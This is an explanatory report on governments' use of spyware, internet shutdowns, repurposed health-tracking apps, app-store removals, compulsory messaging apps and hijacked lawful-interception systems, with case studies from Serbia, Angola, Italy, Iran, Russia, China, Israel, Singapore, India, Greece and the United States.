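The weekly magazine *Radar* soon published documents about other surveillance. They showed that a court had allowed the BIA to watch the magazine's staff from 12 June on suspicion of espionage, according to Infostart's *Pegasusszal figyeltek meg ellenzékieket, újságírókat és ügyészeket Szerbiában* (2026). The surveillance covered the magazine's office and journalists' homes and cars. Three days before the election, the agency's director asked to end the surveillance because it had found no evidence of spying.

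*Radar* also reported that the BIA had monitored the calls and emails of several organised-crime prosecutors from April to October. The official reason was again suspected espionage. The magazine's unnamed sources said the real aim may have been to follow the corruption investigation into the station canopy. The BIA rejected the wiretapping allegations and called them an attempt to destabilise the country.

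These documents concern bugging and interception, not Pegasus. They make it more plausible that a Serbian agency also used spyware on the government's critics, but they don't prove it. The court's approval did little to protect the journalists, whom the BIA watched for four months without finding anything.

As Kosmo points out, an election doesn't automatically replace an agency's leadership or end its technical access to phones. If the BIA or the police do have Pegasus, the new government will inherit it along with the old government's files.

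### A journalist in Angola

Angola has held multi-party elections since 1992, but the same party has governed since independence in 1975. Florindo Chivucute, who runs the human rights group Friends of Angola, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that the country is now "an authoritarian regime".

In February 2026 Amnesty International reported that Predator spyware had infected Teixeira Cândido's phone in May 2024. Cândido, a journalist and lawyer, led the journalists' union until that year. A WhatsApp user with an Angolan number and a traditional Angolan name claimed to represent students who wanted to discuss economic development. Cândido probably tapped a link from this person, which installed the spyware. The infection lasted less than a day, until he restarted his phone. The attacker sent more links in the following weeks, but these seem to have failed.

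The attack on Cândido was the first publicly known spyware attack in Angola. Researchers had previously found computer infrastructure for operating Predator in more than a dozen countries, including Angola. That suggests a customer there but doesn't identify it, and Amnesty did not find out who ordered the attack. According to allAfrica, spokesmen for the presidency and the prosecutor's office told the Committee to Protect Journalists that they knew nothing about it. Cândido noted that Angolan law lets only judges authorise wiretaps, and only for people suspected of a crime. He could not see how a judge could have approved one for him.

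### Activists and journalists in Italy

Italy is an established democracy with independent courts and a parliamentary committee that oversees its intelligence services. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people in various countries that someone had targeted them with Paragon's Graphite spyware. Those who came forward in Italy included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of the migrant rescue group Mediterranea Saving Humans.

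The parliamentary committee reported in June 2025 that the intelligence services had used Graphite on Casarini and another activist from the group. It said the surveillance was legally authorised and part of work on irregular migration. The committee found no evidence that the services had targeted Cancellato, but it did not establish who had. Citizen Lab then confirmed that someone had used Graphite on the phone of a second Fanpage journalist.

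The Italian case is more ambiguous than the Serbian one because the services had permission to watch the activists. The lawful order let the state read the messages of Casarini's group, a prominent critic of the government's migration policy, though supporters could call the authorisation proper control of a powerful tool. The journalists' cases are more troubling because nobody has publicly produced an authorisation for either of them. The Italian, Serbian and Angolan cases show that spyware attacks on government critics occur under very different kinds of regime, but three cases are too few to show how much more common the attacks are in some regimes than in others.

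### How investigators find spyware

Phones keep records of the programs they run, crashes and some network connections. Spyware often leaves traces in these records. Forensic laboratories compare these traces with those from known infections. They can also investigate a web address in a suspicious message, as Amnesty did for the BIRN journalists.

Most people have no reason to send their phone to a laboratory, so investigations often start with a warning from a technology company. Apple sends one when it is highly confident that someone has targeted a user with commercial spyware. The warning doesn't prove that the attack succeeded. In Bajić's case, neither he nor Citizen Lab could establish whether anyone had hacked his phone.

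Recorded cases undercount the attacks for several reasons. An infection may be brief, as Cândido's was, and records disappear over time or when the owner replaces the phone. Android phones keep fewer useful records than iPhones. In 2021 Amnesty found no successful infection on any of the 15 Android phones it examined, but that may reflect the limited records more than the phones' security. Spyware makers also try to hide their software. Amnesty said that whoever built the new version of NoviSpy had taken specific steps to avoid detection by experts.

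Confirmation is slow even when a company sends a warning. The Serbian student learned of the infection at least seven months after it happened. Vicens (2026) reports that Apple's August warnings went to people in 110 countries, but in early September Citizen Lab had confirmed only one Pegasus infection from 2026, the student's.

The known cases miss a lot of spying of every kind. They also probably exaggerate the share aimed at journalists and activists, because an activist who gets a warning has good reason to contact Citizen Lab and a drug trafficker does not.

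Detection depends on phone makers and app companies opposing the spyware. Apple and WhatsApp warn people because the attackers are breaking into their products. If a law required Apple to build a control into every phone, the government would not need to break in, and Apple might have no reason or legal right to warn the owner.

### Evidence for the crime-fighting defence

NSO maintains that governments use its products against terrorism and crime, and that it stops any abuse it discovers. The first claim has some independent support. In January 2022, Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in the *New York Times Magazine* that Pegasus had helped the Mexican authorities catch the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. They also reported that European investigators had used it to prevent terrorist attacks and break up a child abuse ring with suspects in more than 40 countries. According to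 Panagiotopoulos, the US immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2025 for use in drug trafficking cases, though the contract is evidence only of what the agency plans to do.

Police have trouble investigating suspects who use encrypted apps, and spyware is one of the few ways around the encryption, so the successes are believable. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how typical they are, because governments rarely publish how many phones they infect or why. A government that uses spyware successfully against criminals can also abuse it. Mexico caught Guzmán in 2016, the same year that the phone numbers of López Obrador's family and associates began to appear on the leaked list.

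Serbian officials have denied being behind the attacks, and the Angolan spokesmen said they had no knowledge of any. Neither country's authorities have argued that the people in these cases were criminals. Outsiders can check little, because a government that denies hacking a phone will not produce a warrant for it.

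## How are internet shutdowns carried out, and what do they achieve?

Unlike spyware, which lets a government read selected people's messages, an internet shutdown stops everyone in a district or country from sending them. The term covers any deliberate disruption of internet access or of a major communication service, usually on an authority's orders, so it includes both a national blackout and a ban on TikTok. Governments have imposed shutdowns hundreds of times, and these cases show how they behave once they can switch something off remotely.

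### Five methods, from the crudest to the most precise

The internet consists of separately run networks that exchange announcements of which addresses they can deliver traffic to. If a network withdraws its announcements, other networks can no longer send traffic to it. Egypt's internet providers did this in January 2011. A government needs the cooperation of the companies that run the country's international connections, but they don't have to install anything. The method is crude because it cuts off banks and ministries along with protesters. Anyone abroad can also see the routes disappear.

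A less visible method leaves the route announcements in place and discards traffic at the border. This requires a gateway that most traffic must pass through. Iran's is run by the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iran's address blocks visible abroad fell from 85.1% to 54.7% during a shutdown in 2019. In the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026, the share stayed between 80 and 88%, so anyone watching only the announcements would have thought Iran was online.

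An authority can also order mobile operators to stop carrying data, nationally or at particular base stations. The operators already have the necessary controls, so the authority only needs legal power over a few licensed companies. Homes and offices with fixed lines stay online. During the 2022 protests, Iran switched off mobile data at night for about two weeks, roughly 100 hours in total, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). This did less economic damage than a full blackout.

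Throttling keeps people connected but slows their traffic until the connection is no longer useful. It is easy to deny because it looks like a bad connection. Operators can slow everyone down with their ordinary traffic-management tools. To slow a single service, they need deep packet inspection equipment, which examines traffic closely enough to identify it. Rosson and Anthonio write in *Rising repression meets global resistance* that, after protests against a new constitution, Togo throttled the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September 2025.

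Blocking a particular service takes filtering equipment and an up-to-date list of what to block. Iran's filters give a false answer when a phone asks for the address of a banned site. They also read the site's name at the start of an encrypted connection and cut the connection. In Russia and Myanmar each internet provider does its own blocking, so a site may work on one network but not another. People get around blocks with VPNs, and some governments pursue VPN users. After officials in Indian-administered Jammu and Kashmir banned unauthorised VPNs in December 2025, police reportedly penalised around 800 people and searched phones for the apps.

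An allow-list is the most precise method because it blocks everything except approved sites. It defeats most VPNs, whose servers are not on the list. It also takes the most preparation. Every operator must be able to filter by the list, an agency must decide what goes on it, and the country needs its own banks, shops and messaging apps for people to use while everything else is blocked. Iran has built a domestic network for this purpose, which can keep running when the country is cut off from the global internet.

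### Why the two main counts differ

The digital rights group Access Now counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, according to *When repression meets resistance*, a summary of its annual count. It counted 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, keeps a separate record. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports 916 events over those seven years, or about 131 a year, of which 70.8% lasted a day or less.

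| | Access Now | Internet Society |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns | 313 in 2025 | 916 in 2019–2025 |
| Countries affected | 52 | 61 |
| Exam shutdowns in 2025 | 11 | 59 |
| TikTok's suspension in the United States | Counted | Not counted |

Shutdown figures depend heavily on what counts as one shutdown. For example, several governments cut the internet during school exams to stop cheating, and Access Now treats a whole exam period as a single shutdown. Its six entries for Iraq in 2025 cover 36 nationwide cut-offs and another 16 in the Kurdistan region. The Internet Society's figure is much higher, which suggests that it counts many of these cut-offs separately. Exam cut-offs are short, which also helps explain why so many of the events it recorded lasted a day or less.

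Access Now's count is broader than the Internet Society's in other respects. Access Now recorded 95 shutdowns in Myanmar in 2025, many of them local cut-offs during fighting. It also counts the seizure of satellite terminals and attacks from abroad, such as Russian missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid that took regions offline. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) recommends tracking suspected shutdowns caused by other countries, so the society's count probably leaves most of them out.

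Access Now added seven countries to its list of offenders in 2025, bringing the total since 2016 to 100, but not every country on the list has silenced its opponents. Of the seven, Angola and Panama cut off internet access in response to protests, and Cambodia cut connections coming from Thailand during a border dispute. The other four only blocked particular services. Lithuania blocked two Russian social networks, VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, under European Union sanctions. In the United States, TikTok and its sister apps went offline for 14 hours under a law that the Supreme Court had upheld on national security grounds. Albania banned TikTok for a year after a teenager killed another, and Papua New Guinea blocked Facebook for two days.

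Conflict triggered 125 shutdowns in 2025, more than any other cause. Rosson and Anthonio link 64 to protests or political instability and 12 to elections. Six are in both groups, so 70 shutdowns, or 22% of the total, had an openly political trigger. The true share could be higher, since a government can describe a crackdown as a security operation. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns.

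Shutdowns may also spread between neighbouring countries. The Internet Society found that, among countries with no previous shutdown in its data, the chance of a first one in a given year was 9.5% if a bordering country had had one the year before, and about 1% otherwise. But neighbours often share wars and crises, so this doesn't show that governments copy each other.

### Iran's two blackouts in 2026

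Protests over a collapsing currency and rising prices began in Iran in late December 2025 and soon turned into demands for political change. From 29 December, people in Tehran and several other cities reported local outages, mostly in commercial, administrative and protest areas. According to Aceto and colleagues, the authorities seem to have targeted individual providers or mobile masts, which kept the disruption too small to show up in national statistics.

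The national blackout came on 8 January. Traffic began to fall sharply at about 8 p.m. local time and had almost stopped by 10.15 p.m. Separately managed networks collapsed at nearly the same time, which Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka take as a sign that the state company cut the traffic at its gateway. At first the authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give privileged users unfiltered access. Rosson and Anthonio cite a count of 7,002 confirmed killings in the unrest by 12 February, with more than 11,730 further cases under investigation.

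Some service returned on 18 January but soon failed again. A more lasting but partial restoration came a week later, with traffic at about a quarter of its earlier level. Google, Gmail, app stores, ChatGPT and online maps worked, but WhatsApp, which most people could use before the protests, was blocked. The Tehran Chamber of Commerce tried out a scheme in which applicants proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to "misuse" their access. Under such a scheme, the state can withdraw internet access from one person.

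The second blackout, which the authorities called a military necessity, began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. It lasted 87 days, as Dovhaniuk reports in *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*, and losses exceeded $6 million a day, which adds up to more than $520 million. Data in Tehran at times cost $7.50 a gigabyte, about a hundred times the normal price. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reports that officials quietly reserved full access for elites while admitting that the outage had deepened the economic crisis.

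The authorities began restoring access on 26 May. They went ahead even though an administrative court had suspended the decision, according to Finance.ua's *В Иране возобновилась работа интернета после трех месяцев блокировки*. A day later, about 86% of connections worked, but traffic was only around 40% of its earlier level.

Iranians still do not have the internet access they once had. In late June, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) described slower service, with Instagram and TikTok very hard to reach even through VPNs. Freedom House, an American research organisation, lowered Iran's internet freedom score from 13 to 9 out of 100 this year, according to Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس*. On 6 November, *Iran Regime’s Internet Restrictions Threaten Universities, Scientific Progress, and Young People’s Future* (Novak, 2026), published on a site hostile to the government,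 said that restrictions and rising costs were still keeping students offline.

The second blackout is harder to judge than the first because a government under air attack has reasons to fear cyberattacks and leaks of military information. But the January blackout came seven weeks before the war and coincided with mass killings of protesters, so the authorities already had the equipment and were in the habit of using it before they had a military justification.

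### Russia's mobile cut-offs and approved sites

Russian authorities have been switching off mobile internet in one region after another since May 2025, and say that this protects against Ukrainian drones. The monitoring project Na Svyazi counted more than 11,900 outages in seven months, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Moscow residents turn to pagers, printed maps as Russia enforces internet 'whitelist'*. Outages in 2025 totaled 37,166 hours, which is more than the 8,760 hours in a year, so the figure must add together many separate outages. Access Now had verified only 17 domestic shutdowns in Russia when it published its world total, so that total badly understates what Russians experienced.

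The drone explanation is plausible in some places, because Ukraine does attack Russian cities with drones. But Access Now points out that drones don't strictly need mobile internet and that many of the shutdowns happened in areas without attacks. President Vladimir Putin has since signed a law that requires operators to suspend service whenever the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic security agency, asks.

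Russia's digital ministry published its first list of sites that would keep working during internet shutdowns on 5 September 2025. The list covered government sites, banks and large online shops. Mail.ru's *Минцифры добавило в «белый список» сайтов отдельные службы доставки* reports that the ministry later added hundreds more, including a pizza chain and a volunteer group that searches for missing people. The same batch included Duma TV; the channel Solovyov Live, named after a pro-Kremlin presenter; and the All-Russia People's Front, a political movement that Putin founded.

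Mobile internet shutdowns reached Moscow in March 2026. After a week of disruption, operators in the capital began allowing access only to approved sites, though base stations in some districts were still off. Sales of printed maps and guidebooks rose by 48%. A Ukrainian government agency quoted in LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026) said the city had gone 19 days without mobile internet, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making the disruption sound severe.

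The state-backed messaging app Max was on the list, but Telegram and WhatsApp, the most popular messaging apps in Russia, were not. Головне в Україні's *У Москві запрацювали “білі списки” доступних сайтів* reported that the government had not officially published the full list at the time. Telegram and WhatsApp may have been left out for an innocent reason, since the ministry says it chooses from popular services located in Russia. But federal and regional authorities can also propose entries, and the security agencies must approve them. Whatever the reason for a cut-off, the government decides which news Muscovites can read on their phones while it lasts.

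In August the ministry began acting against sites on the list that carried banned content, including advertisements for VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026). By 12 November the list had grown to more than 900 services. The minister, Maksut Shadayev, said then that it had almost reached the limit of what operators' equipment could handle, as Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) reports.

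### Do shutdowns stop protest or hide killing?

The best-known study of how a shutdown affects protest suggests that the shutdown backfired. Egypt cut off the internet on 28 January 2011, during protests demanding that President Hosni Mubarak resign. It also cut off mobile phone service for about a day. In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), Navid Hassanpour used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much an outcome changed in places affected by an event with how much it changed elsewhere. He concluded that the shutdown spread the protests across more of Cairo. When their phones stopped working, many people who had ignored the unrest went outside to find out what was happening. Protesters who could no longer coordinate online gathered close to home, and the police struggled to cover so many places at once.

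One weakness is that 28 January was a Friday and organisers had already called for marches after midday prayers, so crowds would probably have formed outside many mosques with or without the internet. Mubarak fell two weeks later, but a single case can't show how much the shutdown contributed.

In *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (2020), Jan Rydzak, Moses Karanja and Nicholas Opiyo compared protest records with shutdown dates in African countries. They found that shutdowns did not reliably calm protests, which often continued and sometimes grew. In an earlier study of India, Rydzak found that shutdowns were more closely associated with violent protest than with peaceful protest, perhaps because a riot takes less planning than a march.

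Shutdowns may still be useful to a government. Governments order them when they expect trouble, so protests that continue during a shutdown might have been larger without it. In Iran the authorities shut down the internet and shot protesters over the same days, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

The evidence on state violence comes mainly from Anita Gohdes's work on the Syrian civil war. In *Pulling the Plug* (2015), she compared daily killings by government forces with the dates of nationwide network outages. Killings rose significantly during the outages, especially where the army was fighting rebels. Gohdes took this as a sign that the government cut communications to support its offensives.

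Gohdes also tested whether the outages hid killings, by estimating how many deaths went unrecorded. The method relies on the overlap between different groups' lists of victims. If two groups work independently and each list 100 names, with 50 names on both lists, then each group has found about half of the victims. The true total is therefore around 200, and about 50 victims are on neither list. Gohdes used a more elaborate version with several lists and found that the share of unrecorded deaths was not systematically higher during outages.

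That result seems to conflict with the common claim that governments use shutdowns to hide atrocities. Rosson and Anthonio count 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided with grave abuses, but this doesn't show that the shutdowns concealed anything. The result and the claim can both be true if shutdowns delay the news without suppressing it for good. During Tanzania's five-day blackout in October 2025, people filmed police killings and got a few clips out, and the rest became evidence once the internet returned. A delay of several days may be all a government wants, since it postpones foreign pressure until the crackdown is over.

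Gohdes's second study, *Repression Technology* (2020), shows why a government might prefer to leave the internet on. She used software to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the Syrian government into targeted ones, such as the execution of a particular activist, and indiscriminate ones, such as shelling. She compared these with internet access in Syria's 14 provinces between 2013 and 2015. There were more targeted killings in areas with better access and more indiscriminate violence in areas with little access. She argues that security services can use a working network to identify and find people. Access also varied with the fighting, so the pattern could partly reflect where the front lines were.

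Gohdes and Hassanpour seem to disagree about whether a shutdown weakens a government's opponents because Gohdes studied rebels in a civil war and Hassanpour studied protesters in a capital city. Rebel units need communications to coordinate attacks, while a crowd can form because people see their neighbours in the street. A government facing mass protest therefore has less to gain from a blackout than one fighting an armed group.

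### What it costs a government to use the switch

Ordering a shutdown takes a government almost no effort or money. Russian operators must obey the FSB, and Iran's internet traffic collapsed in little more than two hours. Businesses and ordinary people bear most of the economic cost. The government also loses some tax revenue and faces public anger, but officials who keep their own access have less reason to end the shutdown quickly.

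An economy can do without Facebook for much longer than it can do without card payments, and the length of shutdowns is consistent with this. In the Internet Society's data, 83.1% of national shutdowns ended within a day, while the blocks still in force on particular services have a median age of more than 900 days. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out blocks that governments have lifted.

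Allow-lists make a long shutdown less disruptive, since people in Moscow can still pay, shop and order food while Telegram is unreachable. A licensed off-switch in chips could allow similar exemptions, stopping an opposition party's computers while leaving those of hospitals and banks running. Governments have less to fear from a long shutdown when they can choose more precisely whom to cut off.

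The political consequences are harder to predict. Nepal banned 26 social media platforms in September 2025 because they had not met new registration rules. The ban set off mass protests in which more than 75 people reportedly died. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

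## Have device controls with an accepted purpose been turned against protest?

A ban on superintelligence would aim to prevent a catastrophe, a purpose that many people accept. The closest precedents are therefore tools that governments or companies introduced for health, safety or crime prevention and that were later used, or may have been used, against protesters and critics.

### Health codes in Henan

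In early 2020, Chinese cities began giving residents a coloured health code on their phones. A green code let its holder into public places. A red code meant the holder had Covid or might have caught it, and restricted them from entering public venues or using transport.

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Some customers travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to get their money back or to protest outside the banking regulator. In June, customers' Covid health codes turned red. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that the city's investigation found 1,317 affected customers, of whom 446 had arrived and scanned a code at a venue and 871 were outside Henan. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, those 871 had scanned the city's code from home,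 so the system could deter people before they set out.

The order came from Feng Xianbin, who headed a department of the city's epidemic command centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin. Feng was also a senior official in the local Communist Party commission that oversees the police and courts, so he had both responsibility for public order and influence over the health codes. Three other people carried out the order, including a manager at the city's data company.

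Feng lost his Party and government posts. Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits. A lawyer told Sixth Tone that these were internal Party punishments, which did not settle whether the five were legally liable.

The evidence of repurposing is very strong here because the authorities admitted it. Their account of who was responsible is weaker because Zhengzhou's own disciplinary officials ran the investigation. They concluded that Feng and Zhang had acted "without authorization" but did not explain how the two had obtained the names of the banks' customers.

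The scheme came to light quickly because depositors could see their codes change and complain to journalists. The codes of one woman and four relatives in her household turned red on 14 June, then green again that day after heavy press coverage. The city announced the punishments eight days later. But the problem may have continued. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), published in early July, describes more depositors who reported red codes. Many said that a call to the city's hotline turned the code green at once, which suggests that there was no medical reason for it.

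### Text messages from Israel's security service

The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had a phone-tracking system for counter-terrorism before the pandemic. In March 2020 the government let the agency use it to find people who had been near someone with Covid. A year later the Supreme Court restricted this use to people who refused to cooperate with human contact tracers. The court was concerned that the spying could become permanent (NPR, 2021).

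Two months after that ruling, Palestinian protesters clashed with police at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. The Shin Bet used its tracking technology to text hundreds of Palestinians. The message accused the recipient of violent acts at the mosque and added, "You will be held accountable," according to the translation in ACRI's *Threatening Messages from the Shin Bet to Arab Citizens and Residents* (2024).

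Location data can show that a phone was near a clash but not what its owner was doing there. According to The Independent, the Shin Bet later admitted that some messages had gone to the wrong people and called this an isolated error. The agency said it had changed its guidelines, but it defended the tool as proportionate.

ACRI, an Israeli civil rights group, demanded on 12 May 2021 that the messages stop. The legal centre Adalah argued that the messages appeared to breach the court's pandemic rulings, Middle East Eye reports. The attorney general, Avichai Mandelblit, sided with the Shin Bet in early 2022, just as he left office. A civil rights group warned that the decision would have a "chilling effect" on the country's Arab minority, according to The Times of Israel's *Attorney general defends use of surveillance tech against Palestinian protesters*.

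Nobody disputes that the Shin Bet used phone tracking on people around a protest, but it is less clear that this repurposed a health tool. The agency had the technology before Covid and could probably have sent the same messages without the pandemic. The case is better evidence that a security agency will stretch a counter-terrorism power to cover unrest, and that a court ruling on one use may not settle the others.

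### TraceTogether and the Singapore police

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app that recorded which other users had been nearby. Its website said that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Singapore’s COVID-19 contact tracing app can be used in criminal investigations* (2021). That June the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said there was no intention of using the app to catch people breaking existing rules. In a November 2020 survey, 68% of Singaporeans had high or very high confidence that the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

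On 4 January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Tan's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) cites the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets police obtain any data. This older, general law had made the promise false from the start. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not been thinking of the code when he gave his assurance and had since had "sleepless nights", according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*.

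The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) said that the police had already used the power once, to request TraceTogether data for a murder investigation. By then nearly 80% of residents were using the app or an equivalent token, and the government was planning to require them at workplaces and schools. A version had been compulsory for migrant workers since May 2020.

Parliament took up an urgent bill in February 2021. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) explains that police could use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Unlawful protest was not among them. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The bill also required agencies to delete the data once the pandemic ended.

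Singapore repurposed TraceTogether data within ten months of the system's launch, but there is no sign that it did so against political opponents. The police could request the data because the government held it. Apple and Google's rival system kept contact records on people's phones and would have left police with much less to ask for. Singapore's government decided that it no longer needed TraceTogether after 5 January 2024 and shut it down. By 1 February it had deleted all the personal data except the records from a murder case, according to the ministry's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

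### AirDrop in China and ICEBlock in the United States

A government can also restrict phones by asking the company that controls them to do it. Apple can change how iPhones behave by updating their software. In most countries it decides which apps people can install, since its App Store is the only ordinary way to get them. Most owners accept this as protection against malicious software.

AirDrop sends files directly between nearby Apple devices, so internet censors can't block it. In autumn 2022 people in China used it to send strangers posters opposing President Xi Jinping. On 9 November Apple released an update that changed the setting for receiving files from everyone, but only on iPhones in China. The setting previously had no time limit, but now it switched off after ten minutes, according to Bloomberg's *Apple limits iPhone file-sharing tool used for protests in China* (2022). People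 can only spread leaflets to strangers this way if those strangers' phones are open to everyone, and few phones would have been open after the update.

Apple said it wanted to reduce unwanted file sharing, which is a real nuisance because people who leave the setting on can receive offensive pictures from strangers. Apple reportedly planned to apply the limit worldwide, and did so in December 2022. But Quartz asked why the company had rushed out the change unannounced and only in China, and got no reply. Daring Fireball's *‘Everyone’ AirDrop Is Now Limited to Just 10 Minutes for iPhone Users* (2022) called it obvious that the Communist Party was behind the change, since Apple had to comply with Beijing or leave the market.

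Nobody has published an order or a request from a Chinese official. The timing makes political pressure likely, but Apple could also have brought forward a change it already wanted. Either way, the limit had already taken a useful tool from protesters when the "white paper" protests began at the end of the month.

The US government intervened openly against ICEBlock. The app, launched in April 2025, let people anonymously report where they had seen officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was carrying out the Trump administration's deportation campaign. On 2 October, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had demanded the app's removal that day and that Apple had complied, according to Craw and Dou in *Apple complies with Justice Department demand to remove ICEBlock app*. Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration*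 (2025) calls this a rare instance of the federal government getting apps taken down.

Apple said it removed ICEBlock based on information from law enforcement about "the safety risks associated with ICEBlock", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging* (2025). Bondi said that the app endangered officers. Its developer saw the removal as political, telling 404 Media that "capitulating to an authoritarian regime is never the right move" in *ICEBlock Owner After Apple Removes App*.

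Both descriptions of the app are plausible, since a map of officers' locations can help an attacker find them as well as warn a neighbourhood about a raid. Google removed similar apps the same day, saying that they broke its rules and that the Justice Department had not contacted it. The apps may really have broken ordinary store policies, or Google may have expected a demand and acted first. In either case, the government needed no court order or new law to stop new iPhone users from getting an app used mainly by its critics.

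### Compulsory apps in India and Russia

India's government tried to put its own software on every phone. On 28 November 2025 the telecommunications department confidentially ordered manufacturers to preinstall Sanchar Saathi, an app for fighting cyber fraud, within 90 days. The order covered new phones and, through software updates, phones already made, and it barred companies from disabling or restricting any of the app's functions.

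Opposition parties said the government could use the app for snooping, and companies including Apple and Google made clear that they would not comply (Ellis-Petersen, *India*, 2025). The department withdrew the order on 3 December. It said that voluntary downloads had risen tenfold in a day, so it no longer needed to compel anyone (PTI, *DoT drops compulsory Sanchar Saathi pre-install rule after surge in downloads*, 2025). This is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the public row came first and probably caused many of the downloads.

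The app remained a voluntary download. Nobody showed that the government meant to spy with it, and the order never took effect, so this is at most a case of suspected repurposing. As with Green Dam in China, the plan depended on manufacturers and failed once it became public.

Since September 2025, Russia has required every new phone and tablet sold in the country to include Max, a messaging app launched that March by the Russian social media company VK. The digital ministry called using Max "entirely voluntary" but said that schools and employers could set their own rules, according to Centrum.cz's *Rusko šmíruje, jak může. Desítky milionů lidí nutí používat aplikaci Max*. Since May 2026, schools have had to use Max for remote lessons. The authorities have also removed alternatives by blocking WhatsApp in February 2026 and widely blocking Telegram from March.

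About 90 million people now use Max daily, up from 22 million in November 2025. VK counts 140 million registrations, including more than 11 million from abroad, according to UA.News' *Russia claimed to have attracted 140 million users*. Russia's competition authority has opened a case against Apple, which has not preinstalled the app on iPhones.

The best technical account is *The Max Messenger* (2026), for which the digital security group InterSecLab spent nine weeks reading Max's traffic inside the app, before encryption. InterSecLab found that VK's servers can read every message. VK can also change what the app does for a single account, without an update or any sign on the screen. The features it can adjust include VPN detection, transcription of voice messages and more detailed logging. In one test, Max blocked a reply until the user switched off their VPN.

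Selective control of this kind would suit a government that wanted to watch a few opponents without alarming everyone else. InterSecLab collected no evidence that VK or the state had used it that way. Researchers at the University of Michigan showed that Max could secretly capture the screens of small programs running inside it, in 31 of 35 attempts. They did not show that Max does this routinely.

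Tests that found no spying are also weak evidence. The independent group RKS Global monitored Max for 48 hours in September 2025 and saw no unauthorised access to the camera, microphone, location or contacts. But VK can give each account different settings, so that result applies only to the accounts and dates the group tested. Some public claims about Max are also exaggerated. UA.News says that Max can collect a list of the apps on a phone, but InterSecLab found that the component for doing this was inactive and lacked the permission it would need.

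A Russian internet freedom campaigner cited by UA.News says Max's privacy policy lets VK hand data to the FSB and several other agencies on request, so the Russian authorities may not need any hidden feature.

### When outsiders reach the controls

The cases so far involve the government or company that ran the system, but outsiders can also take over a control built for the police. Telephone networks in many countries have a lawful-interception feature, which lets the operator copy a suspect's calls when the authorities have permission to listen.

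In Athens in 2004 and 2005, intruders spied on the Greek government using interception software built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. Ericsson had supplied the exchanges with a basic version of the software. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article saying that the operator would have had to pay millions of dollars for extra hardware, software and passwords to use it. The intruders planted a hidden program in four exchanges and used the interception software anyway.

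The program tapped the phones of about 100 people. IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007) lists the prime minister, his defence and foreign ministers, senior police and military officers, activists and journalists among them. Vodafone Greece's chief executive ordered the program's removal, saying the company had to react immediately. The removal made it harder to trace the intruders, and no court has established who they were. Spinellis, who co-wrote the technical account, says good logging and procedures were badly lacking.

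A promise to leave a control switched off may not prevent its misuse. In the Athens case, Vodafone had never bought the means to use the interception feature in its exchanges, but a skilled intruder was able to use it because it was already installed. An off-switch built into chips could carry the same risk even before any law brought it into use.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, broke into American telephone networks on a much larger scale. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about court-ordered requests from law enforcement, which Beijing could use to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The reported targets included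 phones used by Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff.

The Salt Typhoon hackers clearly reached data about wiretaps, but the public evidence does not show that they got in through a legally required interception system. People often cite the case as proof that they did, and EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, says that they succeeded by exploiting that system. A senior FBI official was more cautious, saying that the hackers had "much broader" aims and that the interception systems were one of several targets, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024).

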